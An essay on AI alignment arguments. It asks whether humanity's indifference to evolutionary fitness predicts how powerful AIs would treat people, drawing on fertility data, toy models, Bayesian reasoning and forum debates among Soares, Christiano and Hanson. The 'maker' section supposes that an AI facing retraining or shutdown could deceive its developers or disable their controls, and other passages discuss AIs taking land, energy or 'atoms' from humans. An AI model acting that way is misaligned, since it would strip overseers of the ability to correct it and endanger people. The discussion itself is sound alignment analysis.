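Both of Benatar's arguments are about suffering. He extends them to every creature that can suffer, so they count against breeding calves as well as having babies. They give no reason to object to a gene spreading through a meadow of grass, assuming grass feels nothing, whereas someone who wanted genes to fail would object to that too.

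### Voluntary extinction

Other antinatalists argue from the harm that people do to one another, to animals and to the environment. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", wants people to stop breeding so that the Earth's living systems can recover. Its leading figure, who goes by Les U. Knight, predicted in the movement's newsletter, *These EXIT Times* (Knight, 1991), that wildlife would return as people became fewer, and that each human life would be worth more. Grist (2010) found him good-natured and noted that he does not call for coercion.

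Knight's supporters want every human line to end, which would reduce the fitness of all human genes to zero. But they want this in order to protect ecosystems, and the movement would lose its main reason to exist if people could live without damaging them. Its members also look forward to other animals multiplying, and those animals carry many of the same genes as humans. They therefore do not oppose fitness in itself, although they would bring about the worst possible result for it.

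### Religious celibacy

Religious celibates usually give up sex and marriage for something they value more. In his first letter to the Corinthians, the apostle Paul writes that an unmarried man can attend to God, while a married man also has to please his wife. Buddhist monastic rules treat sexual desire as one of the cravings that keep people trapped in suffering. A person can be celibate for either reason without regretting that others have children. The Catholic Church, which expects most of its priests to be celibate, also forbids contraception and encourages married couples to welcome children.

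Celibacy may also reduce fitness less than it seems. A son who enters a monastery leaves more land for his brothers, who may marry earlier and have larger families. Since a niece or nephew carries half as many of his genes as a child would, he would need four extra nieces and nephews to make up for two children of his own.

A few religious groups have objected to birth itself. According to the churchmen who persecuted them, the Cathars of twelfth- and thirteenth-century southern France believed that an evil power had made the physical world and that each birth imprisoned another soul in flesh. If that account is right, their position was close to Benatar's, since they wanted to spare someone a bad existence. They could not have been objecting to genes, which were unknown at the time.

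### Sperm banks and the men who father hundreds

In *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that sperm and egg banks pay donors rather than charging them, which is part of the case that few people care about their genes above all. A man can have ten children through a sperm bank without feeding any of them. If spreading his genes were his main goal, he ought to want that more than a promotion, yet people compete far harder for promotions. Yudkowsky and Soares add that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children. There are exceptions, such as Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727 and reputedly had more than 800.

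Payment is an imperfect measure of what donors want. Egg donors undergo hormone injections and a minor operation, so they might expect money even if they were glad to have descendants. Sperm banks reject most applicants, and many countries limit the number of families a donor may help, so a man who wanted hundreds of children could not simply have them through a sperm bank. In France, where the law forbids payment, some men donate anyway. But most men never ask about donating, although it would take little more than some time and a few medical tests. This is hard to explain if they greatly value spreading their genes.

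The most prolific sperm donors look like the best candidates for people who try to maximise their inclusive fitness. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch musician, to stop donating to new parents after he had fathered at least 550 children, when Dutch guidelines allowed 25 per donor. Each child carries half of his genes, so 550 children amount to 275 copies of his genome, compared with one for a man who has two children. Bertold Wiesner, who helped to run a London fertility clinic in the mid-twentieth century, may have fathered as many as 600, though this estimate is extrapolated from DNA tests on a small number of people.

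Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, said in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children. A Moscow clinic has advertised fertility treatment with his sperm, paid for by Durov himself.

None of this shows what these men wanted. Meijer said he was helping people who could not otherwise have children, and Durov said he began by helping a friend. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some people who seem devoted to spreading their genes mainly enjoy beating the competition. A man could also like being chosen, or be proud of having many children. Someone who wanted to maximise his inclusive fitness would also want his siblings to have many children.

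Meijer's donations harmed people whatever his motive. The court found that he had misled prospective parents about how many children he already had. The donations spread his genes extremely well, but they left his children with hundreds of half-siblings, and the children may have to worry about unknowingly starting a relationship with one.

### Dynasties and "be fruitful and multiply"

Cannell thinks loyalty to fitness is more common than this suggests. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that some people in earlier centuries consciously pursued something like fitness. He cites the biblical command to "be fruitful and multiply" and the nobility's talk of bloodlines and legacies. He expects that if people's other drives stopped producing enough children, the genes of those who deliberately seek descendants would spread. He mentions that he is about to have a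 planned child, for reasons he cannot yet fully put into words.

These examples are good evidence that many people want descendants, and not only sex, but weaker evidence that people want to spread their genes. European noble families often left the title and most of the land to the eldest son, sent younger sons into the Church and put daughters in convents to save the cost of a dowry. A duke's illegitimate son carried as many of his genes as the heir did, but usually could not inherit the title. A daughter's children carried as many as a son's, but bore another family's name. Keeping an estate in one piece could have helped a family to leave more descendants in the long run, but the rules make most sense as a way to preserve a name, a rank and a property.

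In Genesis, God tells the first humans to be fruitful. Couples who obey may have ten children because they want to please God. The command also applies to their neighbours, whereas someone trying to spread his own genes would prefer his neighbours to have fewer children than he did.

### What people say about having children

Most people are neither antinatalists nor record-breaking donors, and surveys give a better idea of their motives. UNFPA (2025), the United Nations' reproductive health agency, surveyed adults in 14 countries that together contain more than a third of the world's population. According to *The “real fertility crisis”?*, an article by the advocacy group Population Connection, the survey covered 14,000 people in countries ranging from South Korea, where fertility is extremely low, to Nigeria, where it is high. About one in five adults of reproductive age expected not to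 have the number of children they wanted. Forty per cent of people over 50 had not had the number they wanted.

Money was the most prominent obstacle. UNFPA found that 39 per cent of respondents said financial limits had affected, or would affect, their ability to have the family they wanted. When UNFPA included related problems such as housing and insecure work, more than half named an economic barrier.

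The Pew Research Center asked Americans without children why they had none. *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don't Have Children* (Minkin, Horowitz and Aragão, 2024) reports answers from 2,542 people aged 50 and over, and from 770 people aged 18 to 49 who said they were unlikely ever to have children. The table shows the percentage who called each reason a major one, and people could choose several.

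| Kind of reason | Major reason | Aged 18–49, unlikely to have children | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not want | Just don't want children | 57 | 31 |
| Does not want | Want to focus on other things, such as a career | 44 | 21 |
| Does not want | Don't really like children | 20 | 8 |
| Cannot | Can't afford to raise a child | 36 | 12 |
| Cannot | Haven't found the right partner | 24 | 33 |
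| Cannot | Infertility or other medical reasons | 13 | 15 |
| May object on principle | State of the world, apart from the environment | 38 | 13 |
| May object on principle | The environment, including climate change | 26 | 6 |

Not wanting children was the most common reason in the younger group. In the older group, the most common reason was that "it just never happened", which 39 per cent chose. Pew did not offer younger people that option. Only 32 per cent of the older group had never wanted children, while 38 per cent had wanted them at some point and 25 per cent had been unsure.

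"Can't afford" and "don't want" overlap more than the table suggests. Some people could not feed or house a child. Others could if they lived in a smaller flat, or spent less on holidays and the children they already have, but do not think it worthwhile. Both may truthfully say they cannot afford a child. Someone who cared above all about descendants would put up with far more hardship before saying so.

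Objections on principle are the hardest to count. A woman who mentions climate change may fear that her child would add to the damage, as Knight does, or that the damage would spoil her child's life, which is closer to Benatar's concern. Or she may feel gloomy about the future and have no view on whether other people should have children. In a separate Pew survey in 2023, 47 per cent of childless adults under 50 said they were unlikely to have children. If 26 per cent of those people cite the environment, then even if they all object on principle, they make up only about one in eight childless adults under 50, and a smaller share of all adults that age.

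UNFPA's *Young adults want relationships, children and hopeful futures* (2026) reports a survey of 108,926 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. The respondents do not represent the population of any country, and most already have children. Only 9 per cent wanted no children, according to Heute's *9 von 10 jungen Erwachsenen wollen Kinder*, an Austrian news report. About 80 per cent named the joy that children bring as a key reason for having them, and 72 per cent rated money and housing as an important barrier. UNFPA's *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026) reports that among people still childless at 35 to 39, 79 per cent of men and 72 per cent of women wanted to become parents.

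### How common each attitude appears to be

Wanting children is common almost everywhere, though it is also ordinary for a minority not to want them. Principled opposition to reproduction seems to be much rarer, and its defenders mostly want to prevent suffering or protect the environment. None of the antinatalists, extinction campaigners or celibates clearly wants genes to fail for its own sake. A handful of people may want their genes to spread as an end in itself, but even the most prolific sperm donors are not certain cases. Indifference to fitness therefore appears to be the normal human attitude.

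The surveys support this conclusion only indirectly. None of the reasons Pew listed mentioned genes, so respondents could not say if they hated or treasured them. The closest question asked older people about their worries for the future. Only 11 per cent of those without children often worried about having someone to carry on their values and traditions, compared with 35 per cent who often worried about money. Even a worry about passing on values need not be about genes, since values can pass to people who are not relatives.

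People may also give the reason that sounds best. Saying "I can't afford it" is easier than admitting to a dislike of children, and someone of 70 may no longer remember what she wanted at 30. Cannell could not fully explain his own decision while he was making it. Any questionnaire would miss a wish for descendants that people could not put into words, but the wish should still affect what they do when they could have descendants with little expense or effort. So the scarcity of men offering to pay sperm banks is better evidence of indifference than anything people tell an interviewer about their reasons for having children.

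## Children without their parents' genes

Wanting children and wanting to spread one's genes usually lead to the same behaviour, because most children carry the genes of the people who raise them. To separate the two desires, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine technologies that would let people have children without passing on any genes. Adoption and fertility treatment already offer some choices of this kind, and many people facing them care more about genes than the imagined cases suggest.

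### Three imagined offers

In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The person becomes immune to every illness and stays healthy for much longer, with the same personality and no harmful side effects. They expect some parents to refuse at first, but think almost everyone would accept the treatment once it was cheap and reliable. Because a treated child keeps everything parents usually say they love, the case isolates how much parents care about the DNA itself. A parent whose goal was to pass on their genes would consider treating a childless son about as bad as losing him.

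In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) asks whether parents would protest that almost all the value at stake was destroyed if their children were going to "transition to silicon". His question is about the size of the loss. A parent could regret the missing genome a little and still think that nearly everything important had survived.

Soares also offers to have the reader killed and replaced by an entity that uses the same atoms to spread the reader's genes as effectively as possible. The entity would disregard everything else the reader wants, so the offer tests whether fitness matters more to the reader than all their other desires combined. Someone who wanted only fitness would find it one of the best offers imaginable. Soares says he would gladly die if the replacement pursued what he would want on reflection, so death alone does not make the offer repellent.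 But he admits that he would expect such a replacement to bring him back to life, which makes that deal much better than the original offer.

### How defenders of genetic motives answer

One commenter on the post, PashaKamyshev, says he used to agree with Soares but changed his mind after marrying and having a child. He does care whether his children have genomes, and he doubts that anyone could move a person to silicon. He compares the offer of replacement to soldiers dying for their families. Soares had also asked whether people would give up enjoying beautiful sights for something that served their fitness better. PashaKamyshev would consider it in return for ten more children with his wife and the means to give them a good start. This is closer to loyalty to inclusive fitness than most people come, though he wants well-provided children in his own family rather than copies of his genes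 by the most efficient means.

Another commenter, TurnTrout, questions what counts as fitness. Until now, spreading DNA and spreading the information in DNA have been the same thing, so we cannot tell from the history of selection which one it favoured. If fitness includes spreading the information, and a silicon child kept all of it, the parents could accept the change without losing any fitness. This argument is weaker for the DNA treatment, which preserves the child's personality but need not preserve a record of the genes.

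Martin Randall doubts that imagined offers can show whether people secretly pursue fitness. He argues that people who did would still refuse to give up their love of art, because agreeing would make them less attractive to others. Alex Flint replies that people can ask themselves the question in private, but Randall thinks they may deceive themselves too. If he is right, nobody's answer could count against the theory that people pursue fitness, and only behaviour could test it.

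Ben Pace suggests such a test. Doctors can remove a woman's eggs and other women can carry the resulting embryos, so he suspects that many women could have 50 to 100 children. A population of fitness maximisers would have eagerly adopted this technology. Shoshannah Tekofsky says she knows people who base all their major decisions on the number and quality of their offspring. She replies that a woman who tried to have that many children would risk public condemnation and legal trouble, and that her children might be shunned. These risks could explain why hardly anyone has 100 children this way, but they don't explain as well why so few people seem to regret that they can't.

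Tekofsky made her case at more length in *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, but later marked the post as deprecated and thanked her critics for explaining the different meanings of "optimizer". One respondent accepted that there are evolutionary reasons why parents love children, since that love helped to spread genes, but added that this "doesn't make them your reasons".

### What people choose in practice

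Fertility treatment gives a better idea of how much genes matter to parents. Around 21,400 babies in the UK in 2024 came from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), according to *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), the official statistics of Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA. For 81 per cent of these babies, the patient used her own eggs and her partner's sperm. Another 13 per cent came from the patient's eggs and donor sperm, and 5 per cent from donor eggs and the partner's sperm. Only 1 per cent had no genetic link to the patient or her partner.

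These figures partly reflect medical need. Couples whose own eggs and sperm work have no reason to look for a donor, and people who would be equally happy to adopt may never go to a clinic. But interviews also point to a preference for genetic children. *A conceptual framework for patient-centered fertility treatment* describes one couple who ruled out any treatment that used someone else's genetic material. Others preferred their own eggs and sperm but would consider a donor's if treatment failed. *Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis* calls this preference widespread and argues that it largely explains the demand for techniques to prevent inherited disease. Without that preference, would-be parents at risk of passing on a disease could adopt or use a donor.

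Gay couples who want a child always have to decide whose genes it will carry, if either's. *Gay fathers' motivations for and feelings about surrogacy* reports on 74 men who became fathers through surrogacy. About two-thirds had considered adoption, but only three had attempted it. Half said they chose surrogacy partly because they wanted, individually or as a couple, a genetically related child. Sixty-eight per cent said adoption was less desirable, which may have had as much to do with the adoption process as with genes. Among the men who were not their child's genetic father, 41 per cent also gave genetic relatedness as a reason. Presumably they were glad that the child was related to their partner, which does not increase their own fitness.

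Mitochondrial donation provides stronger evidence, because parents had a simpler way to get a healthy child. Mitochondria, which produce a cell's energy, contain a small amount of DNA outside the nucleus. Children inherit mitochondria from their mothers, and harmful mutations in this DNA can be fatal. In the technique Newcastle Hospitals describes, doctors remove the nuclear DNA from a donor's fertilised egg and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA, taken from the mother's fertilised egg. The child gets nearly all its genes from its parents and most of its mitochondria from the donor. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* that 22 women had started or completed this treatment, with eight live births. All eight children were healthy at birth and were developing normally.

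A donor's egg, fertilised with the father's sperm, would have avoided the mother's mitochondria, but the child would not have carried her genes. An HFEA official said these patients had no other way to have a healthy baby "who is genetically related to them". The patients accepted some risk to have such a child. Three of the babies inherited some faulty mitochondria, which made up 5 to 16 per cent of the total, according to Scientific American's *Eight Healthy Children Born Using Three-Person IVF Technique*. The Newcastle team says that these mutations cause disease only above about 80 per cent, but the proportion could be higher in untested organs. Costa-Borges and Wells (2026), in *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies*, think recent data still leave doubts about how reliably such techniques prevent disease.

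The same women willingly gave up passing on their mitochondrial DNA, and a daughter will mostly pass on the donor's instead. "All we ever wanted was to give our child a healthy start in life," one mother said. In this respect the treatment is a small version of the one that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. But a fitness maximiser would have made the same choice, because the mother gave up passing on only 37 genes and could still pass on half of the roughly 20,000 in her nucleus to a child likely to survive. Her choice doesn't show whether she would also give up the other genes for the sake of the child's health.

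Embryo selection lets parents choose the healthiest embryo without even this small sacrifice, because every embryo carries half of each parent's genes. The Newcastle centre also tests embryos for mitochondrial mutations, and 39 patients had 18 babies this way. Couples' decisions about healthy embryos left over once their family is complete are a better test. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would use them all or give the rest to other couples. Births from donated embryos are only part of the 1 per cent in the British figures, though their number also depends on how many people want such embryos.

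### What the preference for genetic children is about

When people explain why they want a genetic child, they talk about their relationship with that child. The philosopher Heidi Mertes, quoted in *Biogenetic ties and parent‐child relationships*, mentions family resemblance, the bond of "flesh and blood" and the romantic idea of mixing a couple's genomes in one person. She also thinks a good relationship depends mostly on parenting. In *Single fathers’ experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy*, one man says he just wanted the child "to be mine". Some of the fathers in that paper used a separate egg donor so that the surrogate would not be the child's genetic mother, partly to protect their own relationship with the child.

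*In vitro fertilisation mix-ups and contested parenthood* describes a ruling by Singapore's Court of Appeal that lets parents sue for "loss of genetic affinity" when a clinic's mistake leaves them with a child of unintended parentage. Neil Levy and Mianna Lotz, discussed in *Postmenopausal Motherhood Reloaded*, think people value the genetic link too highly. They argue that a couple express their love by deciding to raise a child together, whatever its genes.

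One or two children can satisfy the wish for a genetically related child. A woman who went through years of treatment to have a daughter of her own may not want a second child, though a second would add as much to her fitness as the first. Many people do care about genes, which counts against the simplest version of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. But they mostly want to be related to a particular child, and that desire is a proxy goal like the others. It is more closely tied to fitness than the desire for sex, but people can still easily satisfy it without leaving many descendants.

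### Why indifference can look benign for a long time

An agent can serve an objective very well while giving it no weight. In an illustrative model with invented numbers, an agent has 100 units of resources each period and wants as much of some proxy as it can get. It can spend the resources on an original activity, which yields equal amounts of the proxy and the source objective, or on a substitute, which yields only the proxy. If the proxy is sweetness, the original activity might be eating fruit and the substitute might be drinking diet soda.

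If the agent spends *x* units on the original activity, and each unit yields *a* there and *s* on the substitute, then:

proxy = *ax* + *s*(100 − *x*)

objective = *ax*

The agent spends everything on whichever option yields more of the proxy.

| Period | Original activity's yield per unit (*a*) | Substitute's yield per unit (*s*) | Total proxy | Total objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none available | 100 | 100 |
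| 2 | 2 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 500 | 0 |

Over the first three periods the objective quadruples, and an observer might well conclude that the agent cares about it. Then the substitute becomes slightly better than the original, and the objective falls to zero. The agent's desires are the same in every period, and it never wants the objective to fail. The observer also gets little warning, because the substitute improves from 1 to 3 without affecting the objective.

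Real declines are usually more gradual because people have many desires, differ from one another, and rarely find a perfect substitute for anything. Contraception did not reduce births to zero, for example, because many people also wanted children. But the model still explains why a good record, such as the growth of the human population, is weak evidence of what will happen once people have better substitutes.

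### When a small positive weight helps

Suppose the agent gives the objective a small positive weight, *w*, and maximises:

proxy + *w* × objective

In period 4, a unit spent on the original activity is worth 4 + 4*w*, compared with 5 for the substitute. The agent stays with the original only if *w* is greater than 0.25. If *w* is 0.1, the original is worth 4.4 per unit, so the agent still switches and the objective gets nothing. This weight only delays the switch until the substitute's yield passes 4.4 instead of 4.

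This happens because returns are linear, meaning that the hundredth unit of something is worth as much to the agent as the first. With diminishing returns, each further unit is worth less. To see the difference, suppose the agent can buy the proxy and the objective separately, at one unit of resources each. With linear returns it maximises *p* + *wo*, where *p* is the amount of the proxy and *o* the amount of the objective. A common way to represent diminishing returns is to use logarithms, so that going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much value as going from 50 to 100. The agent then maximises ln *p* + *w* ln *o*, and the best choice is:

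*o* = 100*w* / (1 + *w*)

| Weight on the objective (*w*) | Units for the objective, linear returns | Units for the objective, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 33.3 |

With diminishing returns, even a weight of 0.01 on the objective is enough for the agent to pursue it to some extent. Once the agent has 99 units of the proxy, another unit adds very little, while the first unit of the objective is still valuable.

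The proxy and the objective may have different kinds of returns. If only the objective has diminishing returns, it gets *w* units however large the agent's resources become, so its share shrinks towards zero as they grow. If only the proxy has diminishing returns, the agent gives it 1/*w* units and gives the rest to the objective. With a weight of 0.05 and 100 units in total, the proxy gets 20 and the objective gets 80. An agent that cares only slightly about the objective can therefore still give it most of its resources, if adding more to the proxy would bring little further benefit.

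TurnTrout uses a similar idea to argue against Soares, who expects any mismatch between an AI's goals and human values to grow once the AI optimises in earnest. TurnTrout imagines a copy of himself with the added habit of spending $40 a month on coffee, and doubts that either would have much to fear if the other gained great power. His conclusion holds in the model as long as the copy's desire for coffee has diminishing returns, but a copy who wanted unlimited coffee would be a serious problem.

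The wish for genetic children seems to have steeply diminishing returns, so better donor eggs or artificial DNA would probably not eliminate it. But it could still add little to fitness, because one genetic child in each generation is enough to satisfy it. Whether an agent's slight care for people would protect them also depends on what they need and what else the agent wants to do with them.

### Would the argument condemn human descendants too?

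The economist Robin Hanson thinks this kind of reasoning proves too much. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) addresses Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that selection or training reveals little about what a mind will later want, so powerful AIs would probably kill us and create a future with little joy or value.

Hanson replies that nothing in this argument is specific to AI, because human descendants will also change, through culture as well as natural selection. He divides all future creatures into a small group, "us", and a much larger one, "them". We cannot predict what they will want, and they will be far more powerful than us. By the same logic, they will kill us and we should prevent them from existing, which few people would accept about their own great-grandchildren.

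Some people he spoke to answered that AI may change faster. He expects cultural change to be fast too, and he does not see why speed in clock time should matter rather than speed relative to what the creatures involved experience. When some said that human desires are harder to reshape, he replied that culture makes people quite pliable. He also rejects the assumption that people can influence a new kind of mind only early on, since they might have a long time to observe AIs and reward the behaviour they like.

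A commenter on Hanson's essay answers with an analogy to car engines. Most ways of putting iron together do not make a good engine, and random changes to a blueprint will ruin one, but a competent engineer can change the design and keep the engine running. On this view, joy will survive if beings who value it deliberately create others who value it too.

The analogy justifies treating careful change differently from careless change, but not all human change is careful. Nobody designed the fall in fertility, for example, and most changes in values spread without anyone checking where they lead. Human descendants do have the advantage of starting with much the same bodies and drives as their parents, who live alongside them for decades and help to raise them. A grandson who abandons the family religion will probably still want friends, food and affection. An AI need not share any of these starting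 points. People do make reasonable predictions about their grandchildren, so Hanson's objection weakens the claim that training provides no evidence about later wants, but it does less to weaken the claim that predictions get worse as the new mind becomes less like the old ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of children without DNA to show how completely people would abandon the objective that shaped them, though they expect the parents to be thrilled. Someone who shares Hanson's tolerance for change could likewise accept later generations whose values differ from ours, provided their lives go well by their own standards. This would not be enough for Yudkowsky and Soares, because they fear a future in which nobody is left to enjoy anything.

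## An imagined creator with feelings: why ignoring evolution says little about ignoring a stakeholder

Whether people would survive alongside powerful AIs depends on how those AIs would treat them. Human indifference to fitness is weak evidence about this, because people are *stakeholders*, meaning beings that have their own interests, can be harmed, and can object and respond, while natural selection is not. Optimists infer from this indifference that AIs would leave people alone, and pessimists infer that AIs would not care about people at all. One way to judge both inferences is to imagine that evolution had also been a stakeholder.

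### A maker who wanted descendants

Suppose scientists discover that a being with feelings, here called the maker, spent several million years arranging conditions so that some apes would evolve into people. She wanted people to spread their genes as widely as possible, and she is miserable because she has just learned that they use contraception.

Few people would respond by having ten children, but they would take the news more personally than a textbook chapter on natural selection. They would want to know how badly the creator was suffering, whether they owed her anything, and whether a smaller gesture would console her. A few couples might have another child for her sake. Others might offer to store everyone's DNA or send copies of it to other planets, which would be a small sacrifice for them and might give her part of what she wanted. Some would be angry that she had used them.

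Religious belief gives a rough idea of these reactions. Believers thank their creator, argue about what he wants, and sometimes have large families to please him, though many use contraceptives their church forbids. The parallel is imperfect because believers usually think God is wise and good, and those who expect rewards or punishments may obey out of self-interest. Still, people feel gratitude and guilt toward a creator with wishes, and hardly anyone feels either toward natural selection.

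People may judge such a case too leniently because it puts them in the position of the created being. In Conitzer's thought experiment, humans serve ants, and he expects human readers to lament the humans' position. Readers of the maker's story will likewise tend to side with the people who disappoint her. With AI, humans are the makers. Anyone who finds it acceptable for people to ignore the maker's misery should find it equally acceptable for an AI to ignore human misery.

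### What evolution lacks

The imagined creator differs from evolution most obviously in that it can be harmed or benefited. Nothing is good or bad for natural selection, so a couple who stop at one child do not hurt or wrong it, and even an extremely conscientious person has no reason to feel guilty toward it. People's indifference to fitness therefore shows how they act when their creator has no welfare to affect, but not how they would act if their choices made it suffer.

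Natural selection also cannot object or bargain, but the maker could explain that she minds family lines dying out much more than she minds a smaller population, and people could then offer to freeze a few embryos from each family. People often settle disputes this way with others whose aims they do not share. The maker would have more bargaining power if she had something to offer, such as a cure for cancer, or could make a credible threat. If she were helpless, she could only appeal to people's sympathy. Humans can object to what an AI does, but they might have little to bargain with if the AI became far more powerful than they are.

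Third, the maker can notice the drift and act on it. She could alter human desires, or end the project and start again with another species. People would then have a strong motive to stop her, even if they wished her well. They might hide their contraceptives, send her false birth statistics, or disable whatever she used to change their desires. People have no such motive with natural selection, which corrects drift, if at all, too slowly for anyone to notice or resist. But an AI whose developers can retrain it or shut it down could have reasons to deceive them or disable their controls.

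Finally, evolution has no body, land or energy that anyone might want. Suppose the maker lives on a tenth of the world's best farmland, or her body contains a metal that people need for batteries. People who bore her no ill will might still push her off the land, or cut pieces from her body and tell themselves that she would hardly miss them. They would have to give up the land or the metal to leave her alone, whereas no one has ever had to give up anything to leave evolution alone. Humans are like the maker because they occupy land and use energy that a powerful AI might want for something else.

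### Why neither side can rely on the human record

The optimist is right that people drifted from evolution's "goal" without ever attacking evolution, but they had neither of the usual motives for attacking something, which are to protect themselves or to take what it has. Similarly, a man who has lived alone on an island since childhood has no convictions for assault, but he would have none even if he were violent, so his clean record is no reason to trust him in a crowded bar.

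People gave no weight to evolution, the process that made them, but this is weak evidence for the pessimist's prediction that AIs will give no weight to humans. A man who has always lived alone on an island has never done anybody a favour, yet he may still be generous. Concern for others normally responds to signs that somebody is doing well or badly. Evolution shows no such signs, so people could ignore it completely without suppressing any sympathy they had.

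An agent can also have attitudes toward a stakeholder that are worse than indifference. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a forum post by Soares, one participant asks why an AI that gives a tiny weight to the wishes of weak agents couldn't also give a tiny weight to enjoying its enemies' suffering or exercising arbitrary power over others. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who argues in the same discussion that AIs might be slightly kind, accepts that an AI could care what happens to humans in ways that conflict with what humans want. He disputes the narrower claim that an AI would care so little either way that it would simply use people for their atoms.

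People cannot be cruel or kind to evolution because it has no feelings. Their treatment of it therefore shows no sadism or domination, but also no sympathy. An optimist who calls the human case "benign" has no evidence that sadism and domination would still be absent if the creator could feel their effects.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much an observation should change someone's mind. Suppose an agent is either *caring*, meaning that it gives some weight to the welfare of any being it affects, or *uncaring*. The rule is:

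odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability that an uncaring agent would behave as observed, divided by the probability that a caring agent would.

Almost any agent that did not already want fitness would ignore evolution. Say that an uncaring agent does so with probability 0.99 and a caring one with probability 0.98. The small difference allows for a few caring agents who mistakenly think of evolution as someone they can please. The likelihood ratio is then:

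0.99 / 0.98 ≈ 1.01

Suppose instead that the agent ignores a creature that is visibly suffering and that it could easily help. An uncaring agent might do this with probability 0.9 and a caring one with probability 0.1, a ratio of 9. The caring agent's probability isn't zero because it can be distracted or misread the situation. The table shows how each observation changes the view of someone who starts out trusting, undecided or suspicious.

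| Probability that the agent is uncaring, before | After it ignores evolution | After it ignores the suffering creature |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 50% |
| 50% | 50.3% | 90% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 98.8% |

These probabilities are invented, but the result does not depend on the exact figures. As long as caring and uncaring agents are about equally likely to ignore evolution, knowing that an agent has ignored it gives us almost no evidence about which kind it is.

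Counting billions of people adds little evidence, because likelihood ratios multiply only when the observations are independent, and people inherited their indifference to fitness from common ancestors. Separately evolved intelligent species would be closer to independent cases, but humans know of only one. On these figures, it would take more than 200 such species, all ignoring fitness, to equal the evidence from one agent that ignored the suffering creature.

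The same calculation undermines the optimist's argument. A ruthless agent attacks others whenever it would gain by doing so, and a peaceful one never attacks. Neither would attack natural selection, because it has nothing to take and poses no threat. Both agents are equally likely not to attack, so the ratio is 1 and the absence of an attack cannot distinguish them.

Any estimate of how caring an AI will be must therefore rest on other evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that early humans found it useful to predict one another, and did so by imagining being the other person and seeing what thoughts came up in their own brains. This process is not fully separate from a person's own feelings, so people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. An AI does not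 begin with a humanlike brain to use in this way, and has to learn about human pain from the outside.

They add that culture widened people's sympathy through events that could easily have gone differently. For example, the belief that one God made all human beings helped end most slavery. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves, and they think kindness is much less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI.

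This is a better argument for expecting AIs to be callous than the neglect of fitness, because it concerns where caring comes from. It is also quite speculative, which they partly acknowledge by calling their story of empathy oversimplified. Christiano is unconvinced by a similar list of accidents that Yudkowsky gives elsewhere. If ten separate features of human history each made people somewhat kinder, he sees no reason to think that a different history would have had none. Neither Yudkowsky's argument nor Christiano's reply relies on humans neglecting fitness, for example by using condoms.

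### Would people listen if evolution could shout?

Soares anticipated part of this objection. In the essay where he offers to have the reader replaced by a gene-spreading entity, he considers the reply that natural selection cannot want anything, so no one can say whether it "wanted" people to have many descendants or many copies of their particular genome. Soares agrees that the question is nonsense, but he doesn't find this reassuring. He thinks people would not particularly care if evolution could shout that it had really wanted them to stick to the genes. He also thinks evolution is not coherent enough for anyone to interpret it as shouting anything.

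He expects an AI to see humans in much the same way. It might grant that humans would dislike its plans on some interpretations of what they want, but then observe that their wishes do not form clear goals. He thinks the AI would not even have this conversation, because it would be too busy pursuing its own ends.

Soares's example is the strongest reply to the thought experiment, because even when evolution has a voice, little changes. Most people probably would refuse to devote their lives to copying genes, however loudly evolution asked. But evolution could shout without having feelings. People ignore a car alarm far more readily than a scream, although both are loud calls for attention. If the imagined creator screamed because people's choices hurt her, many would try to reduce her pain without adopting her goal, for instance in the case of the frozen embryos. Soares's example tests whether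 people would obey evolution, and people who refuse to obey someone may still be unwilling to let her suffer.

His point about incoherence raises a separate difficulty. Human wishes do conflict, so an AI that tried to help might not know which ones to satisfy. For example, a smoker wants to quit and also wants a cigarette, and different people want incompatible laws.

In the discussion under Soares's post, Christiano proposes a closer comparison than evolution. He imagines humans meeting a weaker species that can communicate clearly and has preferences about as coherent as human ones, though very alien. The humans gain nothing by killing the creatures and care a little about being kind to them. Christiano asks whether the humans would "help" in a way the creatures considered as bad as death. He thinks most people would ask the creatures, learn that they did not want to be murdered, and not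 murder them. If the creatures hated one form of help, he expects people would try another.

Soares answers that it is easy to wreck someone by fulfilling their wishes. Many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some might commit themselves to one permanently if they suddenly had the power. He thinks humans would find it hard to give aliens power and wisdom in a way that went well by the aliens' own standards. Another participant replies that anyone worried about this can leave the aliens alone.

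Leaving the weaker party alone works only if the stronger party wants nothing it has. Still, someone who doesn't know how to help people well can know that they object to being killed. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on much the same point in the supplement to their book, when they answer people who say that alignment is meaningless because humans have different goals. They think a large majority of people, whatever else they disagreed about, would press a button that kept life on Earth from dying out. An AI capable of taking over the world could surely work that out too.

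Another participant in the discussion sees a danger that better understanding would not remove. As an AI thought harder about what it means to care for others, its idea of kindness might change until it gave no special weight to existing people and preferred to create an improved version of humanity. Christiano takes this to imply that humans would do the same if they reflected for long enough, and he doubts that they would discard 99 per cent of their concern for existing beings. Nobody has watched a mind reflect for that long, so this part of the dispute rests on intuition.

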